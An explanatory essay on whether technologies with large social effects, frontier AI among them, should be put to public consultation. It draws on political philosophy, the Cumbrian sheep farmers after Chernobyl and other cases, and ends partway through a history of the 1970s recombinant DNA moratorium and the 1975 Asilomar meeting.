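# Whether High-Impact Technologies Should Be Put to Public Consultation

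## What public consultation is and why it is asked for

Public consultation is a process in which a decision-maker asks people outside government and the expert field for their views before deciding, but keeps the power to decide. Governments routinely consult on roads and school closures. With new technologies, people usually call for consultation because a few people in a laboratory or a company can release something that changes the lives of millions. People have argued about whether those few must ask first since the 1970s, when biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. The same argument has returned over genetically modified crops, human genome editing and now artificial intelligence.

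Asking the public can mean anything from a company running an online survey to a government holding a referendum, but people who answer a survey have far less power than people who vote.

### The forms, and how much power they give

Consultation is one form of public participation, which ranges from informing the public of a decision to letting the public make it. The definition in the National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* includes processes run by private organisations as well as by states. In *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (2005), Rowe and Frewer distinguish three forms by the direction in which information flows. In communication, it flows from the organiser to the public. In consultation, it flows from the public to the organiser. In what they call participation, a narrower use of the word than the one above, it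 flows both ways.

Written comment is the simplest form of consultation. The organiser publishes a draft, anyone may write in, and the organiser reads the comments and decides. United States law has required comment periods for new federal rules since 1946, according to a survey article on participation in science and technology, *If deliberation is the answer, what is the question?* (2022). A public hearing works in much the same way, except that people speak instead of writing. Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, thought the public was unlikely to have real influence at hearings. His *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989) describes officials who note comments and hear views but rarely share power. Participants in hearings and comment periods also choose themselves, so they may not resemble the wider population.

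An opinion poll samples the whole population, but the pollster writes the questions and the permitted answers, and respondents usually reply without having heard any evidence. A citizens' assembly is meant to be both representative and informed. The organisers pick ordinary people, usually by lot so that the group mirrors the population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. This takes money and time, and people who aren't picked have no part in it. A referendum is open to every voter, but it reduces the matter to one question, nearly always yes or no.

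According to Fiorino, the science-policy scholar Harvey Brooks wanted lay people to have time to consider an issue, access to experts, and protection from lobbyists and the press. Brooks concluded that referendums don't meet these conditions, but that something like a jury might. He would have used even juries sparingly, only when it became necessary to appeal the experts' judgment.

How much power participants have is a separate question from who takes part. The usual scale for power is the *Spectrum of Public Participation*, a one-page chart from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2). It has five levels, each with a goal for the organiser and a promise to the public.

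| Level | The organiser's goal | The promise to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Help people understand the problem and the options | We will keep you informed |
| Consult | Get feedback on analysis, options or decisions | We will listen, and tell you how your input influenced the decision |
| Involve | Work with people throughout, so that their concerns count | Your concerns will show in the options themselves |
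| Collaborate | Share each part of the decision, including the drafting of options | We will build your advice into the decision as far as possible |
| Empower | Leave the final decision to the public | We will do what you decide |

Under IAP2's definitions, the organiser gives up the decision only at the "empower" level. Written comments, hearings and polls normally sit at "consult". An assembly can sit at almost any level, depending on what the organiser promised before it met. A binding referendum sits at "empower", so it is no longer a consultation. At "consult", the organiser also promises to explain what it did with the comments it received, which is more than the everyday use of the word implies.

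IAP2 does not treat the higher levels as better. Which level is legitimate depends on the goals, the time and resources available, and how much people care about the decision. IAP2 Canada's *Designed Spectrum Evolution*, a summary of users' feedback on a planned revision of the chart, records calls for stronger promises and for reconsidering the words "consult" and "empower".

### Leaving it to scientists, or to elected governments

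The main alternative to consulting the public about a new technology is scientist-led deliberation, in which researchers in the field set the questions, choose the participants and draft the rules for their own work. Researchers understand the technology best, often see a hazard before anyone else knows the technology exists, and can act without waiting for a legislature. But they also tend to want the research to continue, and nobody outside the field chose them.

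Elected governments differ because their authority comes from an election. Ministers and legislators can decide a particular issue without consulting anyone, but they can lose office if voters dislike what they did. Fiorino describes a mainstream school of democratic theory that considered this enough control. He replies that a scientific and technical elite now has a large part in social decisions, and that officials frame the issues in technical terms that exclude the lay public. Elections also give voters little control over any single technology, since each voter has one vote to cover taxes, hospitals and crop genetics together.

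These arrangements can be combined. A minister may consult the public before deciding, and the decision is still made by elected government. Scientists may draft rules that a government later adopts. But only public consultation brings in people who neither hold office nor have expertise in the matter.

### Fiorino's reasons for participation

Fiorino (1990) compared five ways for lay people to influence decisions on environmental risk, including hearings, surveys and citizens' review panels. The article also gave three reasons for participation that later writers have continued to use. Kiss (2014) sets them out in *Why Should the Public Participate in Environmental Decision-Making?*

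His normative reason is that rule by technical experts conflicts with democratic ideals, because people have a right to take part in decisions. IAP2's statement of values, in the *Spectrum of Public Participation*, gives that right to the people a decision affects, a claim philosophers call the all-affected principle. The instrumental reason is that participation leads to better results and makes decisions more legitimate, meaning that people have more reason to accept them even if they disagree. The substantive reason is that lay judgments about risk are as sound as experts' judgments, and sometimes sounder, because people outside a discipline notice problems and solutions that its members miss.

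Different evidence would undermine each of these arguments, so it matters which one someone relies on. The claim that consultation improves decisions fails if the public has nothing to add, but the argument that people have a right to take part would still hold. The claim that consultation makes decisions easier to accept fails if people come away angrier than before, which can happen. Fiorino cites research on hazardous-waste sites which suggests that people support a siting decision more readily when they had a chance to influence it, but he also reports Robert Reich's warning that public deliberation may stir up controversy rather than settle it.

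The reasons for consulting the public also favour different forms of consultation. If people have a right to be consulted, everyone affected should have a say, which favours a vote. If the aim is to gather knowledge, the organiser should seek out the people who have it, and a random sample of the population may be a poor way to find them.

### What the sheep farmers knew

The case usually cited for the substantive reason comes from the hill farms of Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the British uplands. Scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible. Six weeks later the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, supposedly for three weeks, and then extended the ban indefinitely. The sociologist Brian Wynne and his colleagues interviewed the farmers at length,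 and Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) reports what they said about the experts.

Scientists wanted to test whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would keep the contamination out of grazing sheep. They spread it at different concentrations on plots of hillside and fenced sheep in on each plot. The farmers pointed out that these sheep were used to roaming open fells and would become less healthy behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the work for the reason the farmers had given.

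Officials also advised keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley pastures so that the caesium would pass out of their bodies. But hill farms in the area have very little valley grass, and a full flock would have stripped it within days and damaged the next year's breeding. One official expected caesium levels to drop once the sheep were eating imported feed such as straw, but a farmer told the interviewers that no sheep he knew of would "even look at straw".

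The scientists' largest mistake was to predict a quick fall in contamination from studies of clay soils, which lock caesium up. Caesium stays mobile in the acid peat of the uplands, so the grass keeps taking it up and the sheep keep eating it. The farmers did not spot this mistake. According to Wynne, some ecologists said afterwards that they had known and had told the government at the time, but that the official advisers had ignored them. Consulting more scientists could have corrected the error without any help from the public.

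The farmers' suspicions about the source of the caesium had more merit than the experts acknowledged. Many farmers privately suspected the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex, which had long been secretive about a reactor fire in 1957. Government scientists insisted, based on the isotopes, that the caesium came from Chernobyl. Officials later conceded that only about half of it came from Chernobyl, and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

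So the case is good evidence for a fairly narrow claim. The farmers were specialists in a craft that nobody had written down, and the decision fell within it. They were not a random sample of the British public, and such a sample would have known nothing about valley grass. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of a book that took Wynne's study as its model, drew a less flattering lesson from such interviews, which was that local people had great trouble understanding science and distrusted experts. The review granted that the scientists had ignored sound advice about the experiment.

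### Five questions to ask of any process

It is hard to tell whether participation delivers what its supporters hope for. Researchers have proposed criteria, such as the social goals by which Beierle (1998), in *Public Participation in Environmental Decisions*, would judge each mechanism. Yet *If deliberation is the answer, what is the question?* reports only scattered evidence of progress and no robust evaluation, although participation does take money, cause delay and prevent some research. It also notes that organisers have an incentive to leave their goals vague, because they can then call any outcome a success. The same is true of the organisers of a scientists' meeting if they announce no test for it. Five questions apply to both public participation and scientists' meetings.

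- Who set the question? Framing, the choice of which questions are open for discussion and which are left out, can settle a good deal before anyone speaks. Expert analysis offers no protection: Stirling, in *"Opening up" and "closing down"*, argues that it is as open as public participation to framing that serves to justify a decision.
- Who took part? A sample drawn by lot, a self-selected crowd and an invited list of specialists support very different claims about what people think.
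- What did they learn? Deliberation at its best is a process of learning, as a 1996 report from the US National Academies puts it, and need not end in agreement. A poll taken cold measures something else.
- What did they conclude, and where did they disagree?
- What changed? If the decision-maker would have done the same thing anyway, the process may still have honoured a right or won acceptance, but it did not improve the decision.

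The end of the Cumbrian case illustrates these questions. The restrictions lasted 26 years. They initially covered some 9,000 farms and over 4 million sheep across the country, according to Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*. In November 2011 the Food Standards Agency opened a twelve-week public consultation on lifting them. It asked whether anyone had evidence against its finding that the risk to people who ate the lamb was low. The 15 responses came from some of the farmers, farming unions, the meat industry, a health agency, a county council and others. Respondents could read the agency's risk assessment, and its officials went to meetings with farmers in North Wales. Most respondents agreed with the agency, though a few Welsh farmers feared for the reputation of their lamb.

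The agency lifted every restriction on 1 June 2012, as it had proposed. The policy had changed because experts advised regulators in 2007 and 2009 to consider the dose a consumer would receive rather than a fixed limit on contamination in the meat. As far as Nisbet's account goes, the farmers influenced only how the agency explained the decision to shoppers.

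## Whether great impact alone gives the public a claim to be consulted

The simplest case for consulting the public about a new technology rests on the size of its effects. In steps, it runs:

1. The technology will greatly affect people's lives.
2. People should have a say in decisions that greatly affect them.
3. So whoever decides about the technology should consult the public first.

A critic can doubt that anyone knows a technology's effects early enough for premise 1 to be useful, or can reject premise 2. A critic can also accept both premises but dispute the conclusion, because being consulted may not give people a say, and the people a government would consult may not be the ones the technology affects. Philosophers have argued mostly about premise 2.

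### How far the all-affected principle reaches

Premise 2 is a version of the all-affected principle. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law, that what touches everyone alike needs everyone's approval. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who gave the principle its usual modern wording, thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. But he then listed awkward results, such as that people who pay more tax might deserve more say. Another came from a Latin American friend, who told him, half seriously, that his people should take part in US elections because American politics affected them so much.

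Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, found a deeper problem in the usual version, which is circular. To know whom a decision will affect, one has to know what the decision will be, and that depends on who takes part in making it. Banning a new crop affects the farmers who wanted to grow it, while allowing it may give a grievance to neighbours whose fields the pollen reaches. Goodin proposes counting everyone whose current position would change under at least one possible outcome.

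That removes the circularity but includes nearly everybody. Someone also has to choose which decisions go on the agenda, and almost any could. Goodin writes that, applied fully, the principle means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". He still kept the principle, and suggested that, since a world electorate isn't available, international law might at least compensate people for the harm others' decisions do to them. In a later chapter, published in *Empowering Affected Interests* (2024), he argues that electorates were drawn around territory because neighbours used to affect each other most, but that people now have frequent and deep dealings with others far away.

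Some philosophers have tried to make the principle more manageable. David Owen (2012), in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, defends the version that includes only those actually affected, which Goodin had called incoherent. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, examine weighting votes by how much a decision affects each person. But none of these versions gives national borders special standing. A national consultation on a technology that will spread worldwide leaves out most of the people the technology will affect, so anyone who relies on impact alone must regard nearly every real consultation as far too small.

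### Technologies that order life as laws do

A narrower argument is that the public should have a say in technologies that shape public life as much as a law would. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner compared technical innovations to acts of a legislature, because both can set up a framework for public life that lasts for generations. One of his examples is the mechanical tomato harvester, developed by University of California researchers from the late 1940s. The machine was so expensive that only large farms could use it profitably. By Winner's figures, California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, though they produced more tomatoes than before. By the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner did not think anyone had plotted this, but he objected that a change as large as a land reform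 had happened without the scrutiny a land reform would get.

In *Democracy and Technology* (1995), Richard Sclove argues that citizens should be able to take part in shaping technologies because technologies are part of their society's basic circumstances, which citizens should be able to help shape. The book opens with Ibieca, a Spanish village whose houses got running water in the early 1970s. Families bought washing machines, and the women stopped meeting at the village washbasin, where they had done their laundry and exchanged news.

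Sclove's premise is better than premise 2 because it covers only the things that structure a common life, much as people expect a vote on the constitution but not on how their neighbours decorate their homes. The comparison with laws has limits, because a law commands people and the state enforces it, whereas the harvester affected people through prices. Californians also had a claim to be consulted about the harvester that didn't depend on its impact, since a public university had developed it. A consultation in Ibieca probably wouldn't have changed much, because people who had carried water home from a fountain were unlikely to vote against taps.

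Sclove had better evidence that ordinary people can handle such questions. In *Living Democracy*, a 1996 Democracy Now! interview, he described citizen panels that Denmark had run 12 times by then. He credited them with parliament's decision to go slow on animal biotechnology, with strict limits on genetic screening in hiring and insurance, and with a ban on irradiating food other than dry spices. Sclove was campaigning for such panels, and he offered no test of whether parliament would have done the same without them.

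Another argument starts from consent. A surgeon needs a patient's permission before imposing a risk, so it seems odd that a company can impose one on a whole population without asking. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), holds that everyone has a right not to have others expose them to risks of harm. Since an absolute right would prevent anyone from driving a car, he says it can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

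This argument applies to any risk that people can't avoid, whether small or large. But it doesn't directly justify consultation, because other people's approval can't replace the consent of someone who refuses, just as a poll of a hospital ward doesn't give a surgeon permission to operate on an unwilling patient. Requiring individual consent would give each person a veto, which would block every technology. Under Hansson's weaker condition, consultation has the more modest purpose of finding out whether the people who bear the risk also get the benefits and regard the exchange as fair.

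### Nozick's suitors

The best-known attack on premise 2 is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). In one of his examples, four men propose to a woman. Her choice will deeply affect all four, and others who hoped to marry one of them, yet nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. In another, the conductor Arturo Toscanini leads an orchestra whose income depends on his name. Most of the musicians would have to take worse jobs if he retired, but that gives them no right to a say in his retirement. Nozick also imagines someone who lends a bus to a group for a year. The group build their lives around it, and when the owner returns they claim a say in what happens to the bus. He thinks their claim plainly has no merit.

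Of these examples, the bus is the closest to technology, because people come to depend on tools they don't own. By Nozick's reasoning, a company that closes an online service owes its users no vote, however much they depend on it, because how deeply a decision affects people does not determine who has the right to make it. He allows that the owner should perhaps consider the effects on others.

ANU's *Thesis Proposal Review*, an abstract of a philosophy talk, adds an example. If Sherlock bets Mycroft £500 that Mary will accept John's proposal, her answer will affect Sherlock, but the bet can't give him a right to influence it.

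Anna Stilz (2024), in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, argues that in organisations, as in private matters, being greatly affected by a decision does not by itself give people a say in it. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, which mattered to them. They outnumbered the university's students and staff, so if they had a vote on admissions, Harvard would probably have to admit them and could hardly go on doing what it exists to do. Stilz accepts that justice limits Harvard's choices, for instance by forbidding it to reject people for their race, but she thinks the decision is otherwise Harvard's alone.

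Nozick's cases refute premise 2 as it stands, but they help a technology company less than they seem to. Each case begins with an undisputed right, such as the woman's right to choose her husband or the owner's right to have the bus back. With a new technology, people often dispute whether the developer has such a right. Nozick also excludes actions that aggress against people or steal from them, so his reasoning protects a firm that outcompetes its rivals but not one that poisons its neighbours. The hard cases are those in which a firm might harm its neighbours but nobody can state the probability.

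Joseph Carens (2024) points out in *Membership within and beyond Borders* that, in the marriage example, a democratic process had already limited whom the woman could choose. In the early 1970s she could choose freely among four men, but if two of her suitors had been women, the law would have ruled them out. So even where the developer has every right to choose, the public can have a claim over which options are available. Carens also warns that including everyone in a decision doesn't make the outcome right, since some options should be ruled out no matter who votes for them.

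### A claim only for those under command

Many theorists prefer the coercion principle, also called the all-subjected principle, to the all-affected principle. It holds that only people subject to a government's authority have a claim to influence it, because the government's power to command and punish is what needs their approval. Fung and Gray link this reasoning to Locke and Rousseau.

Under the coercion principle, people have no claim to be consulted by a company that releases a product, however great its impact, because the company commands nobody. A law that permits, restricts or funds the product does bind people, so they have a claim to influence that law. But citizens can already influence it by electing the legislature, so the principle gives them no extra right to be consulted.

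Goodin objects that governments also affect people they don't command. A government that sets a fishing quota binds only its own fishermen but changes the catch for everyone who fishes those waters. The Soviet Union had no authority over the sheep farmers of Cumbria, so under the coercion principle they had no claim to a say over the Chernobyl reactor, even though its caesium fell on their hills. Coercion is a good reason to give people a vote, but it can't be the only one, because a government or a company can wrong people it has never commanded.

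### The shipping container and the web

The shipping container and the World Wide Web are also counterexamples to the view that great impact alone gives the public a claim to be consulted. In April 1956 the trucking owner Malcom McLean sent 58 containers from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. According to Marc Levinson's *The Box* (2006), loading loose cargo then cost almost $6 a ton, and McLean's staff put the cost for this ship at about 16 cents. Over the next decades the container made most dock work unnecessary, emptied the old piers of Manhattan and London, and allowed factories to move to other continents. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web in 1989 at the physics laboratory CERN, which put the software in the public domain in April 1993 so that anyone could use it.

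Neither McLean nor CERN consulted the public, and few people now think they were wrong not to. If that judgment is right, great impact alone does not give the public a claim to be consulted. A defender of premise 2 could reply that the public should have been consulted, but it's not clear what they would have been asked. In 1956 nobody could have described to a citizens' assembly the world economy that the container would help create.

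The dockers did get a say in some places. In 1960 the longshore union on the US Pacific coast agreed to let employers bring in machinery in return for job guarantees and a fund for early retirement. The union had this influence because its members could shut down the ports. Its members, who had the most at stake, got more than a consultation would have given them, but people outside the union who also depended on the docks for their living got nothing.

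These two examples also favor the case against consultation because both turned out well. Asbestos spread through the world's buildings without consultation too, and nobody cites it to show that consultation is unnecessary. Even in that case, the public needed a hearing less than it needed honest research and a regulator willing to act.

### Whether a consultation is a say at all

Even if premise 2 holds in some form, the conclusion replaces "have a say" with "consult". Stilz thinks that having a say must mean real influence over the outcome, through a vote or something like it. She points out that a kindly monarch might listen to all his subjects and weigh their interests, and they would still have no power. The organiser of a consultation is in the monarch's position. So if people have a right to a say in Stilz's sense, consulting them is not enough.

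On the weaker reading, great impact requires decision-makers to take people's interests into account. Almost every moral view accepts this, as Stilz says, but consultation is only one way to do it, and not always the best. She imagines factories in Peru whose smoke drifts into Bolivia. If both countries vote together and nearly all of the 30 million Peruvians want to protect the industry's jobs, the 10 million Bolivians lose. An international commission that hears both sides and allows appeals, but gives neither a vote, might treat the Bolivians better.

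Owen offers an intermediate reading, in which the principle identifies the people to whom decision-makers owe a justification. This suits consultation rather well, because at IAP2's "consult" level the organiser promises to report back, which amounts to promising to justify the decision.

Elected legislatures may already do all this, since they weigh the interests of those affected and debate their reasons in public. This is a good reply where a legislature has taken up the matter, but the philosopher Andrew Feenberg (1992), in *Subversive Rationalization*, doubts that it usually has. He argues that the people who run technical systems, such as corporate and military leaders and the professional associations of physicians and engineers, have far more control than voters over decisions that shape daily life, including how cities grow and which innovations go ahead.

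Legislatures also answer only to their own voters. Fung and Gray take an example from a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Even if every American approved, the countries with worse storms would have had no say. A public consultation in the United States wouldn't help them either, because it would include only the same Americans who elect Congress. Giving those countries a say would take treaties or a consultation that crosses borders.

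### Collingridge's dilemma

Premise 1 has its own problem, which is timing. David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could change it cheaply, but they don't know enough about its consequences to know what to change. By the time they can see the consequences, the technology is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

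A law requiring public consultation on every high-impact technology would not have applied to the web in 1989, when Berners-Lee's manager wrote "vague but exciting" on the proposal. By the time anyone could see what the web had done to newspapers, billions of people were using it, and whether to have a web was no longer a real question. The law would have covered some technologies that came to little, such as the Segway scooter, which its inventor, Dean Kamen, said in 2001 would be to the car what the car had been to the horse and buggy. Developers would also quickly learn to stop making such predictions in public, because a grand forecast would legally oblige them to consult the public.

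The dispute over who counts as affected runs into the same difficulty. If only people who are actually affected count, nobody can list them until it is too late to choose, but if anyone who might be affected counts, that includes everyone at the start. In *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, Hultin Rosenberg (2020) proposes counting those affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the authority and capacity to take. He means this as a test for who belongs in a state's electorate. It would be workable as a trigger for consultation, but weakest early on, when consequences are hard to foresee and a consultation could change the most.

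The dilemma isn't equally bad for every technology. Sometimes researchers suspect a particular hazard before they run the experiment, as they did with recombinant DNA, so the public can be asked about it while the choice is still open. Collingridge advised people to stop relying on forecasts and to prefer technologies and decisions they can easily correct when they turn out badly. On that view, a rule for consultation should depend less on how large the impact will be and more on how hard it will be to undo. It should also provide for asking the public again as the technology develops, because people's answers about the dust from early cars would not be much use in deciding about motorways.

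### Brennan and Landemore on competence

Even a well-timed consultation might collect bad answers. In a January 2015 survey by Oklahoma State University, about 80 per cent of American respondents supported mandatory labels on food containing DNA, even though nearly all food contains it.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan bases an objection of principle on this sort of ignorance. He asks readers to imagine a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence, or out of dislike. Nobody would think the defendant obliged to accept the verdict. Brennan concludes that people have a right not to have incompetent bodies impose high-stakes decisions on them, and that electorates are often such bodies. He would consider giving more power to informed people, for example through extra votes for those who pass a test of basic political knowledge. If he's right,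 great impact counts against consulting everyone, because people can demand more competence from those who decide for them when the stakes are higher.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who has since made a proposal about AI with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, took the opposite view in *Democratic Reason* (2013), arguing that a large and varied group can reach better answers than a small group of the ablest people because its members see a problem in different ways. She draws on the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which only the juror who grew up in a slum knows how people hold a switchblade. For formal support, she cites a 2004 study by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who simulated problem-solvers searching for the best solution to a hard problem. A random group beat a group of the best individual performers, who searched in similar ways and so got stuck in the same places.

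Landemore also uses Condorcet's eighteenth-century theorem about majorities. If each voter independently has a 55 per cent chance of picking the right one of two answers, the majority in a group of 101 will be right about 84 per cent of the time, and in a group of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent. But if each voter's chance is 45 per cent, the larger group is almost certain to be wrong. Brennan relies on this possibility in his reply, arguing that voters' mistakes lean in the same direction, so adding voters does not cancel them out.

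Critics have also challenged Hong and Page's theorem. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that it is mathematically trivial and can't support conclusions about real groups of people. The theorem also assumes that every group member has some ability at the problem and that all members agree on what counts as a better answer. Landemore's strongest answer, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is that nobody knows in advance which perspective will matter, so any test that screens people for competence will also screen out knowledge the group needs.

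Brennan and Landemore continued the argument in *Debating Democracy* (2021), and neither has settled it. Their dispute matters less for consultation than one might expect, because Brennan objects to incompetent people holding power, and in a consultation the officials keep the power. His objection applies much more to a referendum on gene editing than to a citizens' panel. Landemore's case depends on people having heard evidence and argued with each other, so it lends little support to an online form and none to the DNA poll.

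Both arguments are also about getting the right answer, but some questions about technology don't have one that experts could find. A toxicologist can estimate that a chemical will cause one extra death per million people, but is no better placed than anyone else to judge whether that is acceptable for the sake of cheaper food. Brennan can fairly reply that people who know what they value still choose bad ways to pursue it. That is a reason to ask the public about values and leave estimating the risks to toxicologists.

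### Conditions that repair the argument

Great impact can still help a government decide which technologies to examine. Fung and Gray describe a modest version of the all-affected principle as a "tripwire". When a decision harms people's important interests and they have no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate, though the investigation may find that the trouble lies elsewhere. A technology's great impact can be used in the same way. Whether the public has a claim to be consulted then depends on further conditions, five of which answer the objections above.

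- **People can't refuse the harm.** This answers Nozick. The rejected suitor loses something he never had a right to, while someone downwind of a factory loses something that was theirs. It's the condition that turns an interest into a claim.
- **The effects are hard to reverse.** This answers part of Collingridge's dilemma. If a society can withdraw the technology later, it can wait and see. If it can't, people have to speak on poor information or not at all.
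- **The disagreement is about values more than facts.** This answers Brennan. Where the dispute is factual, more research will usually help more than more opinions.
- **No accountable body is already deciding.** This answers the point about legislatures. It has an awkward side, because a consultation needs someone to run it and act on the result. If no public body is in charge, the public's first claim may be that one should be.
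- **The choice is still open.** Without this, a consultation is theatre, however strong the claim behind it.

The table applies the conditions to four technologies, each at the time when a consultation would have had to take place.

| Condition | Shipping container, 1956 | Recombinant DNA, mid-1970s | GM crops, Europe, late 1990s | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm people can't refuse | Mostly no: lost jobs and trade, but no physical danger to bystanders | Possibly: an escaped organism could infect people outside the laboratory | Partly: labels let shoppers avoid the food, but neighbouring farms can't refuse pollen | Yes for accidents and misuse that hit non-users; less clearly for lost jobs |
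| Hard to reverse | Not at first; yes once ports had been rebuilt | Yes, if an organism spread | Partly: farmers can stop sowing, but genes may persist in other plants | Yes for models whose weights anyone can download; less so for models a company hosts |
| Values more than facts | Mainly a question of who should bear the cost | Both: the hazard was unknown, and so was how much risk people would accept | Both: safety, but also what farming is for | Both: experts dispute the risks, and people differ on what they would risk for the benefits |
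| No accountable body deciding | Partly: regulators and port authorities had powers over freight and docks | Largely true: scientists were drafting their own rules | No: ministers and regulators had to approve each crop | Partly: some governments have laws, but companies decide most of what they train and release |
| Choice still open | Yes, but nobody could see what it was | Yes | Yes for planting in Europe | No for whether such models exist; yes for later models and how companies release them |

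The public seems to have a claim only if people can't refuse the harm, and consultation seems a sensible way to meet that claim only if the choice is still open. The other conditions make the claim stronger or weaker. GM crops in Europe show that a government might have good reason to consult even when accountable ministers are already deciding, because their scientific advisers can't settle a dispute over what farming is for. Values and facts are also hard to separate in practice, because people who distrust a regulator will dispute its facts as well.

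The comparison between the container and AI is awkward for supporters of consultation on AI. Much of the public worry about AI is about jobs, but people who think that McLean owed the dockers nothing when he made their work unnecessary can't easily say that an AI company owes translators or programmers a hearing because of job losses alone. Supporters could say that the dockers should have had a hearing too. That position is respectable, and it would also cover a great many ordinary business decisions. Otherwise, the case for giving the public a special claim to be consulted on AI has to rest on the risk of accidents and misuse that people can't escape by declining to use it.

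## How biologists wrote their own rules for recombinant DNA, 1971–1976

Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Biologists suspected it could be hazardous while there was still time to decide how to proceed, but nobody put that decision to the public. Between 1971 and 1976, a fairly small group of researchers halted some of their own experiments and then drafted the rules under which the work could resume. People still cite the case both for and against leaving such rules to scientists.

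### A monkey virus in a gut bacterium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to know whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. In 1971 his group prepared to splice bacterial genes for processing the sugar galactose into SV40, a virus that infects monkeys. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the group, wondered whether the hybrid DNA would also copy itself inside *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

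SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes cultured human cells look like tumour cells. Several million people had already received it by accident in the first polio vaccines, which manufacturers grew in monkey kidney cells that carried the virus. They showed no sign of extra cancers. But a gut bacterium carrying the virus's DNA was a new route into the body, and the fear was that such bacteria would escape, settle in people's intestines and give them cancer.

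Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, near New York. On 28 June 1971 Robert Pollack, a 31-year-old microbiologist at the laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. Donald Fredrickson reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that Pollack in effect told Berg to use a virus that doesn't grow in "a bug that grows in your gut". Fredrickson was not neutral, because he had issued the federal rules as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. But he interviewed participants and used the original tapes, and his account is unusually detailed.

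Berg asked other scientists what they thought, and that autumn he told his group to postpone putting the hybrid into *E. coli*. They joined the two kinds of DNA in 1972 but went no further. It probably mattered that the objection came from outside Berg's laboratory. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for a research institute that wanted lessons for AI safety, reports Pollack's later remark that he would probably have rationalised his worries if his own work had been at stake. Berg also noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky.

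### From one telephone call to a moratorium

Berg then helped organise a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 100 biomedical scientists came, and the organisers invited no press. The participants found no evidence that any virus they reviewed had caused cancer in humans. They also argued about how much danger to accept. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be justified by the lives the research could save. James Watson, who had worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the work.

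Meanwhile the technique was getting much easier. In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at a particular sequence and leaves "sticky" ends. Any two pieces cut with this enzyme will stick together, whatever organisms they come from. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to combine two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Each plasmid made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic, and the combined ring made *E. coli* resistant to both.

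Boyer described this work at a research conference in New Hampshire in the summer of 1973. Someone in the audience called out that they could now combine any DNA. Two younger researchers asked the chairs to make time to discuss the hazards, and on the last morning those still there voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. They also voted to publish the letter, and the journal *Science* printed it in September.

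The academy asked Berg to lead a study committee, and he met six colleagues for a single day in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments. The letter that followed in July, by Baltimore, Zinder and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, did so. It asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment:

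- making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to produce toxins, where the bacteria didn't already have them
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA

The committee also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. Watson signed the letter, and so did Boyer and Cohen, although it restricted the use of their own method.

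Nobody had the power to enforce this moratorium, yet Grace found that everyone observed it. Time's *DOOMSDAY*, a magazine report from the period, found no comparable self-policing since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data. It helped that the signers had kept the list of banned experiments short, partly so that others would accept it. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that it was possible to keep things under control, in a way, because only "a very tiny number of people" did such work then.

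### Asilomar, 24–27 February 1975

The international meeting also took place at Asilomar. Berg took suggestions but chose the guests himself. About 90 of the roughly 150 participants were American, and the rest came from a dozen other countries. Nearly all were molecular biologists, including a few from companies such as Merck and General Electric. Berg invited individuals rather than organisations, so nobody represented laboratory technicians or people living near the laboratories. Four lawyers and 16 journalists also came, and the journalists had to promise not to file stories until the conference ended.

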